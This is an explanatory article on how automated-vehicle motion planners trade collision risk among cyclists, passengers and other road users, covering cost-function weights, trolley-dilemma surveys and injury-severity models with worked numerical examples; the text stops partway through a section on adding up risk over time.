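# How automated vehicle planners distribute collision risk among road users

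## What a motion planner decides

In an automated vehicle (AV), a computer does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions. Robotaxis are the best-known kind, and Waymo's have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). An AV's motion planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it.

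The choice of trajectory affects people outside the vehicle as well as those in it. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room comes closer to the traffic on the other side. Braking hard for a pedestrian puts the car's passengers at risk of being hit from behind. Almost all of these choices end without a collision, so they don't appear in crash records, but over millions of miles they affect which road users get hurt more often.

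### From sensors to movement

*Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) describes the traditional design at the robotaxi developer Motional as a sequence from sensors through perception, tracking and prediction to planning. Most robotaxis carry several kinds of sensor. In Waymo's cars, lidar (a laser scanner) measures shapes and distances, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works in rain or fog. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, size and position, and tracking software follows each object over time.

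Prediction software then estimates a range of possible movements for each road user. For example, the research planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped distribution of uncertainty around it. The vehicle's planner uses these forecasts to choose a trajectory, which control software converts into steering, throttle and brake commands.

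Hu notes that each stage passes on only the information that engineers selected, and that small errors in perception grow on the way to the planner. If the perception software misses a cyclist, giving more weight to the cyclist's safety in the planner will not help.

### One planning cycle

Suppose an AV comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car approaches in the other lane. The physically possible trajectories form a continuous range (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021, *Autonomous Driving Ethics*), so a classic planner begins by sampling some of them. One common method, the lattice planner, draws smooth curves with different sideways end positions, durations and final speeds, and adds candidates for following and stopping. Here the sample would include staying behind the cyclist, squeezing past within the lane and swinging out across the centre line.

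Next the planner compares the vehicle's position at each future moment with the forecast positions of everyone else. For each candidate trajectory, the 2022 algorithm calculates each person's collision risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. Harm is the estimated severity of the person's injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate it from the speeds and masses involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They leave out personal traits such as age, sex or health.

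At this point, some planners reject any candidate trajectory that breaks a hard limit, whatever its score, unless every available trajectory breaks it. The 2022 planner, for example, sets a maximum acceptable risk. In the paper's cyclist example, overtaking exceeds that maximum and staying behind does not, so the car stays behind however much time it loses. Other planners rank rules in a priority order, so that no gain on a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one.

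The planner scores each surviving candidate with a formula called the cost function and picks the trajectory with the lowest score. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, the score is the sum of terms for risk, discomfort (from acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes) and slow progress. Numbers called weights set how much each term counts relative to the others. When no candidate passes the filter, their planner scores the candidates on risk alone. This rule also covers unavoidable collisions, in which every physically possible trajectory ends in contact with someone or something.

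The vehicle starts to follow the selected trajectory, and the cycle repeats almost immediately with new sensor data. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes the same loop of proposing, ranking and selecting at the self-driving truck company Aurora, where it runs "many times per second". The vehicle therefore drives only the first small part of most plans. If the oncoming car speeds up, the next cycle can drop the overtaking manoeuvre. Once the AV is alongside the cyclist, though, fewer good trajectories remain, so an early choice to pull out limits all the later ones.

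### Three people on one stretch of road

An automated vehicle that gives a cyclist more room when overtaking is less likely to hit the cyclist, but it moves further into the path of an oncoming car, which raises the risk for that car's driver and for the automated vehicle's own passenger. Human drivers face the same problem. *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking* (2020), a test-track experiment in which participants overtook a robot cyclist, treats overtaking as an interaction between the driver, the cyclist and the oncoming traffic.

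The AV's speed also affects the oncoming car and the cyclist differently. Suppose the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, the oncoming car does 50 km/h, and the AV must gain 30 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. At 50 km/h the AV needs 3.6 seconds, in which the two cars together cover 100 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 2.7 seconds and the cars cover a little over 80 metres. The faster pass leaves a larger gap to the oncoming car, but any contact with the cyclist would do more harm.

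The calculation below shows how the weights determine the planner's choice. Its figures are invented, in arbitrary units, and leave out comfort. The score is the sum of the three risks and the delay, each multiplied by its weight.

| Candidate | Cyclist's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Passenger's risk | Delay | Score, all weights 1 | Score, cyclist's risk doubled | Score, delay halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
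| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 15 | **8** |
| Pass close | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **10** | 18 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 11 | **14** | 11 |

With equal weights, the AV passes close to the cyclist. If the cyclist's risk counts double, the AV passes wide, and the oncoming driver and the passenger carry more of the risk. If delay counts half as much, the AV waits. The road, the forecasts and the risk estimates are the same in all three cases, and in each case probably nobody gets hurt.

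### Planners with written trade-offs

In a planner with a written cost function, engineers can read the weights. Written distances can serve a similar purpose. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its settings, and its *Avoidance module for static objects* lists the room the vehicle must leave when it passes a stopped object. In the example settings for cars, the vehicle always keeps 0.2 metres and adds up to 0.3 metres more where there is space. For parked cars, the fixed part rises to 0.7 metres because a door may open or someone may step out. A separate module handles moving obstacles, with a default sideways offset of 0.8 metres.

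Autoware's tuning guide includes a trade-off with these numbers. It first bars a small vehicle from using the opposite lane, which protects oncoming traffic. The vehicle may then lack room to pass a stopped car, so the guide cuts the adjustable margin from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. The vehicle gets through more often but passes closer to the car. Anyone can find that line and object to it, but it doesn't specify the resulting risk, which is higher at 50 km/h than at 15 for the same gap.

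Readable weights are also not always chosen for ethical reasons. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) built sixteen textbook planners and set their cost weights and clearances by random search. For one of the benchmarks, the search selected settings that kept the planned path close to a human driver's and collisions rare, so nobody had to decide how a cyclist's risk should compare with a passenger's.

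### Learned planners

A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines an end-to-end planner as a single trainable system that maps sensor data directly to a planned trajectory. The system can be trained to imitate recorded driving, or it can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in simulation, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. Its trade-offs then depend on the choice of recordings or on the size of the rewards and penalties.

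Tesla has gone furthest in this direction among the large companies. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said the company had replaced its separate modules with one large network that turns camera images and other data into steering and acceleration. His main reason was that human preferences are hard to write down. A car that meets a large puddle can drive through it or cross into an empty oncoming lane, and he argued that it would be difficult to compare the two with an explicit cost function. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he wrote, "By training on human data, the robots learn values".

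The puddle is a fair example of what written rules handle badly. The claim about values is weaker, because recordings show what drivers do, and some drivers pass cyclists far too closely. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) himself called the worst human drivers dangerous. Someone has to choose which driving the network copies, and that choice partly determines how the car behaves, as weights do in a planner with written rules. The same talk describes an earlier version of the software that came close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person in the car intervened. When Tesla replayed the scene in simulation with newer software, the car left more room. Autoware's users would make such a change by editing a number, whereas at Tesla it came with a new version of the network. The replay doesn't establish a general rule for how much room the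 car will leave pedestrians.

Most other companies describe planners that combine methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that predicts other road users' movements and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo trains it partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. A separate onboard layer acts as a kind of hard limit on the learned planner by checking every trajectory it proposes. Waymo says this layer, which also uses AI, tests trajectories against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

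Motional's newer planner keeps the old loop but uses learned models for its steps. One model proposes trajectories, and another ranks them by a formula that combines safety, comfort and similarity to human driving. Aurora also learns its ranking, by training a reward function that makes expert drivers' trajectories the most probable. Bagnell adds that engineers write some rules by hand, mostly for rare events such as wrong-way traffic, where recordings of good driving are scarce. One requirement is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one.

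Written and learned planners differ only in degree, because a cost function can also be learned. The research planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a network to estimate a cost for each trajectory the car could reach. When judging a particular system, it helps to know which trade-offs a person can read and change, and which can be found only by testing.

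Written planners also remain competitive. Look kept the perception of UniAD, a well-known learned driving model, and replaced its planner with each of the sixteen textbook planners in turn. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. This shows that a developer can have readable weights without accepting poor driving, but not that written planners are better in general, since one newer learned model reached 44.9 on the same scenarios. The results also don't show how either type distributes risk among road users, because the score combines collisions with route progress, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, and the obstacles that the simulator inserts are all cars.

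### What outsiders can inspect

Research planners are the most open. Geisslinger and colleagues released their code, so anyone can trace how changing a weight moves risk from one person to another. But they left the proper values to future public debate and weighted all their ethical principles equally in the simulations, so the code shows how a trade-off works but not which one a company would make. Some learned models are open too. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents Alpamayo as an open family of driving models, simulators and datasets, and the latest model produces a written explanation with each trajectory. These explanations can help engineers find the source of a mistake, but they do not state how much one person's risk counted against another's. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's full driving system also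 includes a safety evaluator and classical software, so the open model is only part of what would run in a car.

Public information about planners in vehicles already on the road comes from patents, company statements and crash reports. Patents describe designs that a company may or may not use. Company statements explain the architecture. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, wrote that Waymo had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce" when it described its system in December 2025. But none of the accounts from Waymo, Tesla, Aurora or Motional gives a weight, the size of a reward or the threshold at which a safety check rejects a plan. Crash reports record what a vehicle did and whom it hit, but rarely the trajectories its planner rejected.

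Courts can still judge whether an AV's behaviour met the duty of care, the legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards others on the road. Regulators can compare the behaviour with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how a competent human reacts. Researchers can measure how much room AVs leave when they pass cyclists. Inferring the weights from such measurements is much harder, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the table above, the AV passes close to the cyclist with every weight at 1, and it would do the same if delay counted three times as much.

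## Does the trolley dilemma describe the planner's problem?

When an AV overtakes a cyclist, its planner shifts small risks from one person to another, and probably nobody gets hurt. Much of the debate about AV ethics concerns a starker case, in which the car is certain to kill someone and the only choice is whom. The case comes from the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967. In Foot's version, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track with five people on it or steer onto a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and added a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

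Most people accept turning the trolley but reject the push. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of respondents found the switch permissible and about 10% the push. Thomson's "problem" was to explain this difference, since either act kills one person to save five. The philosophers started from the verdicts and looked for a principle to explain them, while writers on AVs have mostly used the same cases to find out what a car should do.

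### The case for the dilemma

A human driver in an emergency has about a second to act and little experience of the car at its limits, so nobody expects a considered moral choice. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that a computer can compare several ways of crashing in that time, using logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. The programmers had time to think, so it is fair to ask them for reasons that nobody would demand of a panicking driver. Even a perfect automated vehicle would face this issue, because other people can still crash into it. Goodall's example is a car waiting at a red light, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

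A driver's reflex affects one crash, but a rule in software that thousands of cars can run applies in every similar crash. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, argued that even unlikely events are bound to happen with millions of AVs on the road, and that a program needs a rule for such events even if they never happen. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, see this need as an opportunity as well as a burden, because a society can now decide before an accident how it should turn out.

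### What people chose in surveys

If someone has to set the rule in advance, they could ask the public. The largest attempt to do so is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. In a typical dilemma, an AV's brakes fail, and it either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

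The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers used visitors' choices to estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. Visitors had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

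Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their respondents' answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and respondents from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. A company that wanted to follow local opinion would therefore need different rules in different markets.

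Bonnefon and colleagues had already found a different conflict, between what people approve of and what they would buy. They ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. In the third, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised casualties.

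Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but have a personal reason to choose a car that protects them. Regulation, the usual remedy for such conflicts, might backfire here. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. If such a rule delayed the adoption of safer cars, the delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The researchers warned that these were early attitudes and might not last. The question about buying an AV also applies better to private cars than to robotaxis, whose passengers choose a ride without buying the car.

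### Where the comparison fails

In the Moral Machine, every death is certain and the car identifies every character correctly. Awad and colleagues themselves called these assumptions technologically unrealistic. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status and sometimes miscount people. Geisslinger and colleagues add that an AV has no information on how many people are in another car, where they sit or whether they are wearing seat belts. Better perception may weaken the objection about identifying people, but it will do less to make outcomes predictable, because they also depend on what other people do in the next second.

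The trolley can take only two tracks, whereas an AV can choose from a continuous range of trajectories, many of which involve braking. The Moral Machine rules out braking by assuming that the brakes have failed. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Davnall's (2019) argument that, because of how tyres grip, braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to a trolley-like case. They object that the argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances. Hölzer also recommends braking by default, because swerving involves other road users whose reactions the car cannot predict. The trolley dilemma also leaves out how the danger arose, which may matter if, for example, one of the people at risk walked out against a red light.

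Nobody knows how often real dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues called the frequency "extremely hard to estimate", since drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They argued that society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants no rule, but rarity still matters when setting priorities, because a rule that applies once in a billion miles will affect fewer people than one that applies every time a vehicle overtakes.

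The surveys also face an objection about method. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine had produced some of the preferences it recorded by forcing participants to choose one group over the other. They surveyed people in the US and Britain and gave half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Without that option, 87.7% of participants saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who had it chose equal treatment. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally.

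The Moral Machine team replied that the wording favoured the third option, because the word "kill" appeared only in the other two. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Visitors still strongly preferred saving more lives and saving the young, but they asked for equal treatment regardless of social status, contrary to their earlier choices. The sliders started at positions estimated from those choices, which may have influenced the answers, although the pattern was similar among visitors who moved a given slider.

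The preference for saving the larger group holds up best. Paulo and Kirchmair's book cites Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% of respondents favoured it, even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer reads the supplementary data as showing 81.6% for equality instead. The published exchange fits the book's reading better. The Moral Machine team names many-versus-few as the one question on which equality was not the most common answer, and Bigman and Gray report only one substantial change in their second survey, on lawfulness.

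Even a flawless survey would show only what people prefer. Hölzer warns against inferring what a car should do from such data, and Awad and colleagues agree that policymakers need not follow public opinion. Goodall says in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that respondents "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Surveys help predict which decisions will cause outrage, but a regulator who adopts a preference still has to justify it.

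### From dilemmas to risk management

Goodall's 2014 paper already contained an alternative. In its main example, an AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The AV can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane and causes a severe one if it doesn't. Goodall proposed a simple score for each trajectory:

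f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the trajectory, x is a possible outcome, s(x) is the severity of that outcome and P(x | X) is its probability if the AV takes the trajectory. In effect, the score is collision risk summed over all possible outcomes. The table applies the score to the bridge, with invented severities and a 20% chance that the bus returns to its lane.

| Trajectory | Chance of a crash | Severity, only a driver on the bus | Score | Severity, passengers on the bus | Score |
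|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Hit the bus head-on | 100% | 5 | **5** | 7 | 7 |
| Squeeze past | 80% | 10 | 8 | 14 | 11.2 |

The AV hits the bus head-on if only the driver is aboard. If the bus were more than 50% likely to return to its lane, the AV would squeeze past instead, so a better forecast changes the decision without any change in values. If the bus is carrying passengers, the AV drives off the bridge with its own passenger inside. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but someone still has to decide whether to add up injuries to different people. Goodall called the severity function the most morally difficult part of the calculation.

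Geisslinger and colleagues built on Goodall's 2016 paper, *Away from trolley problems and toward risk management*, to develop a risk-based approach to motion planning. They argue that a planner often cannot predict when a critical situation will begin, so it would be hard to switch to a separate set of crash ethics at the right moment. A method based on collision risk works in every situation, from routine lane-keeping to an unavoidable collision.

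On this view, the trolley problem is a limit case of risk management. Geisslinger and colleagues set every probability of collision to 1 and every death to a harm of 1. The total risk is then 1 for hitting one person and 5 for hitting five, so a planner that minimises total risk hits the one. Two other principles in their framework give a tie. Considering only the worst-off person gives both options a score of 1, and adding up the differences between people's risks gives both a score of 5.

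They then changed the case so that the five people would only be injured, with a harm of 0.2 each. Total risk is then 1 whichever way the car goes, but the other two principles both favour hitting the five. The weights used in everyday driving therefore also determine what the car does in a dilemma, even if the engineers who set them never considered one.

### What remains of the dilemma

Paulo and Kirchmair know that real outcomes are uncertain, but they defend the thought experiments as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase from the philosopher James Robert Brown. Just as a laboratory experiment excludes disturbances to isolate one cause, a trolley case removes probabilities and road conditions to isolate one moral question. In the bridge example, that question is whether the AV may sacrifice its passenger to spare more people on the bus. The question is easier to see when the outcomes are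 known, and learning that an outcome is 80% likely doesn't answer it.

This is a good defence of using trolley cases to examine a principle, but it works less well for turning the answers into rules for vehicles. Hölzer objects that the book sets probabilities aside when it defends the dilemmas, then stresses in its advice to regulators that "probabilities matter". Someone who has decided that a car should kill one person to save five still doesn't know whether it should swerve when that means accepting a 30% chance of killing one to avoid a 10% chance of killing five. Swerving would reduce the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.3, but a person who thinks it worse to redirect a danger than to let it continue might still reject it.

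In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes accepts that manufacturers don't program trolley problems, but notes that a car in such a situation "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether engineers designed the behaviour or it emerged from other rules. His own solution relies on the duty of care and rejects any comparison of lives. His point about behaviour also applies to learned planners and to a rule of always braking in lane, which leaves most of the danger with whoever is in front. A developer can decline to rank victims, but the car's response will still affect some people more than others, and a regulator can reasonably ask to see that response in simulation.

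### Small risks over millions of trips

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, recast the dilemma in statistical form. Geisslinger and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that AVs implicitly decide who faces a greater risk, rather than choosing outright whom to sacrifice. The bull bar in the title is a metal frame on the front of a car. The European Union prohibited bull bars after studies found that they increased the danger to vulnerable road users, even though nobody could have identified the people the ban would save.

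A calculation with invented figures shows how the trolley's structure returns. Suppose that engineers can choose between two settings for overtaking cyclists. With the narrow setting, each pass has a 2 in 10 million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and a 1 in 10 million chance of seriously injuring someone in a car. With the wide setting, the chances are 1 and 1.5 in 10 million. For a fleet that overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, the expected injuries are:

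| Setting | Cyclists injured per year | Car occupants injured per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Wide | 10 | 15 | 25 |

An injury is extremely unlikely on any single pass under either setting, but the yearly totals are fairly predictable. If the passes are independent, the number of injured cyclists under the narrow setting will fall between about 11 and 29 in most years. Engineers who switch to the wide setting can expect ten fewer injured cyclists and five more injured people in cars each year. The objections about uncertainty and rarity are much weaker here, because overtaking is common and the uncertainty largely averages out. The car also doesn't need data on anyone's age or status. It only needs to detect that one road user is on a bicycle.

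The statistical version still differs from the trolley problem because nobody, including the engineers, knows in advance who the victims will be. People who cycle as often as they ride in cars could accept the wide setting out of self-interest, since it lowers their overall risk. People who never cycle would only lose by it, so the lower total risk doesn't settle whether the distribution is fair. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving relied on a similar distinction in 2017, when it rejected sacrificing innocent people but allowed programming that reduces the expected number of victims before anyone can identify them.

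The planner can also wait behind the cyclist. The trolley problem has no such option, so a debate built on it misses the trade-off between safety and delay, which may affect more people than any choice between victims. The surveys also provide little evidence about this trade-off. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, were not asked how many seconds a passenger should wait to spare a cyclist a risk of 1 in 10 million.

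Finally, the driver in Foot's case knows how many people are on each track, while a planner's developers depend on estimates of risk. Correcting those estimates from crash records takes a long time. Goodall cites a calculation that an AV would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. Measuring the difference in risk between two overtaking settings could take much longer. In the example above, if the true risk to cyclists were a third of the estimate under both settings, the narrow setting would injure fewer people overall.

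## Estimating the risk to each road user

Collision risk has two parts, the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, and both are estimates. Some of the estimation steps involve value judgements that a developer makes before setting any weights.

### From forecast to collision probability

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues gets its forecasts from a neural network called WaleNet, which *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes in detail. The network takes in up to two seconds of a vehicle's past positions, the recent positions of its neighbours and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it produces a bell-shaped distribution over the vehicle's position, which is wider when the forecast is less certain. Training penalises the network for assigning a low probability to the place where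 the vehicle actually went, which discourages overconfident forecasts.

The planner then takes the area that the AV would occupy at the same moment and adds up the probability inside it:

p(t) ≈ ∬ f(x, y, t) dx dy

Here f is the forecast density for the other road user's position at time t, and the integral covers the AV's outline. Since the other vehicle also takes up space, the planner uses three distributions, centred on that vehicle's middle, front and rear. The planner repeats the calculation for every time step of every candidate trajectory, looking two seconds ahead.

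Suppose the AV is level with a cyclist one metre away, and the forecast of the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres (an invented figure). The two would touch only if the cyclist were at least 2.5 standard deviations closer to the car than forecast, which has a probability of about 0.6%. If the gap is 1.5 metres, the probability falls below 0.01%.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm model but a quicker test for collisions. The system first checks whether the AV's outline would overlap the other road user's if that road user were at their most likely position. The collision probability is zero if the outlines don't overlap and e^(−D²/2) if they do, where D is the distance from the AV to that position, measured in standard deviations.

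The two methods can give very different collision probabilities. With Li and Okhrin's test, the cyclist in the example has a probability of zero at either distance, because the outlines don't overlap on the expected paths. A pedestrian's most likely position might instead be exactly where the middle of the AV will be, with a standard deviation of 5 metres in each direction. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the integral then gives about 5%, since the pedestrian could easily be somewhere else, while Li and Okhrin's formula gives 100%. A risk limit that suits one planner may therefore make no sense in another, even if both express it as a probability times a harm.

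### How much harm a collision would do

The harm model begins with the sudden change in each party's velocity, which crash researchers call delta-v. For a road user A who collides with B, it is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the closing speed, which is the sum of the two speeds in a head-on collision and the difference between them when one party runs into the back of the other. The fraction in front divides the closing speed between the two parties, and the lighter one gets the larger share.

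A logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1, then turns delta-v into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability that, if a collision happens, the person suffers an injury of level 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS). The scale grades a person's worst injury from 1 (minor) to 5 (life-threatening), and "MAIS3+" covers serious injuries and everything worse. The coefficient c₁ sets how quickly H rises with delta-v, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Multiplying H by the probability of a collision gives the probability that the person is seriously injured or killed.

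Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records from the Crash Report Sampling System of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They made one curve for people protected by a vehicle and a higher one for vulnerable road users. Impacts on the driver's side appeared worse in the records, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so they made the model symmetrical. Without that correction, the planner would have slightly favored hitting other cars on the passenger's side, even when someone was sitting there.

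### A car hits a pedestrian

If an 1,800 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,800/1,875 × 10 = 9.6 m/s and the car's by 75/1,875 × 10 = 0.4 m/s.

The table below converts these changes into risks using two published curves quoted in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019). For pedestrians, the risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. For people in the front seats of a car, it is (Δv/71)⁴, with Δv in miles per hour. These curves cover deaths, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues' model covers serious injuries, so the table illustrates the method, not their planner's output. The closing speed is 10 m/s in every row.

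| Person | Change in velocity | Risk of death if the collision happens | Risk of death if the collision has a 1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit by the car | 9.6 m/s | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Passenger in that car | 0.4 m/s | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 4 billion |
| Passenger in a car that hits an identical stationary car | 5.0 m/s | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Passenger in a car that hits a stationary truck 20 times heavier | 9.5 m/s | 1 in 120 | 1 in 12,000 |

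Differences in mass explain much of this. The European Commission notes that a heavy goods vehicle can easily have 20 times the mass of a car, and that the lighter vehicle absorbs most of the energy. But the pedestrian is about three times as likely to die as the passenger in the last row, even though both experience almost the same change in velocity. That ratio is rough, because the pedestrian curve comes from German crash data and the passenger curve from US crash tests. Still, it shows why a single curve for everyone would underestimate the danger to people without a vehicle around them.

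A heavier car makes little difference to the pedestrian. Increasing the car's mass from 1,200 to 1,600 kg raises the pedestrian's change in velocity only from 9.4 to 9.6 m/s. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) draws the same conclusion from earlier research on small cars and SUVs. Speed matters far more. Increasing it to 15 m/s raises the pedestrian's risk of death from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 9.

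The passenger's risk is harder to estimate with a logistic curve, because the curve never reaches zero. The pedestrian formula gives a 1 in 1,000 risk of death at an impact speed of zero. Geisslinger acknowledges this flaw in the harm model but expects it not to matter, since two road users at a standstill don't collide. But when a car hits a pedestrian, the car's delta-v is also close to zero, however fast it was going. The planner therefore estimates the passenger's harm from the least accurate part of the curve, and probably overstates it relative to the pedestrian's.

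### Which injuries count

Using MAIS3+ to measure harm follows common practice. *Determining Safe Speeds* (Road Safety Foundation, 2025) reports that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury, and that most studies of safe speeds look for the speed at which the risk of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10%. Choosing MAIS3+ is also a value judgement, because a different severity threshold changes how much a slow collision counts.

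Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, summarises research in which the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 25 km/h for pedestrians hit by cars and at 55 km/h for people in cars that collide head-on. On the pedestrian curve used in the table, the risk of death is about 1% at 25 km/h and reaches 10% at about 52 km/h. A planner that counted only deaths would therefore assign a pedestrian collision at 25 km/h about a tenth of the harm that a planner counting serious injuries would, and would accept closer passes at low speed.

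Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. In effect, their model assigns the same harm to death, a lifelong limiting injury, and a serious injury from which a person recovers fully. If two trajectories each carry a 5% chance of a MAIS3+ injury, the model doesn't distinguish between them, even when nearly all of those injuries on one trajectory would be fatal. An injury at level 2 adds nothing to the calculated harm, even if it causes a permanent limp.

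A developer could use a separate curve for each injury level, such as those Wang (2022) produced for NHTSA in *MAIS(05/08) injury probability curves as functions of delta V*. The developer would then have to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death. Many people would be uncomfortable making that comparison, but a developer who uses a single threshold also makes it, by counting one serious injury as equal to one death.

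### Adding up risk over time

A two-second trajectory has a separate risk for each road user at every tenth of a second, and the planner has to reduce these to one figure. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest because the risks at successive moments depend on each other. For example, a cyclist who has swerved into the car's path after one second is probably still there a tenth of a second later.

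If the AV spends one second beside the cyclist in the earlier example, it faces a 0.6% probability of a collision at each of ten time steps. The maximum is therefore 0.6%, but if the steps were independent, the probability of at least one collision would be 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 5.8%. The true probability lies between these two figures. Because the planner keeps only the maximum, it treats a quick pass and a long ride alongside the cyclist as equally risky if their highest per-step probabilities are the same.

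Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, add the risks up instead:

J = (w / N) × Σ γ(n) R(o, n)

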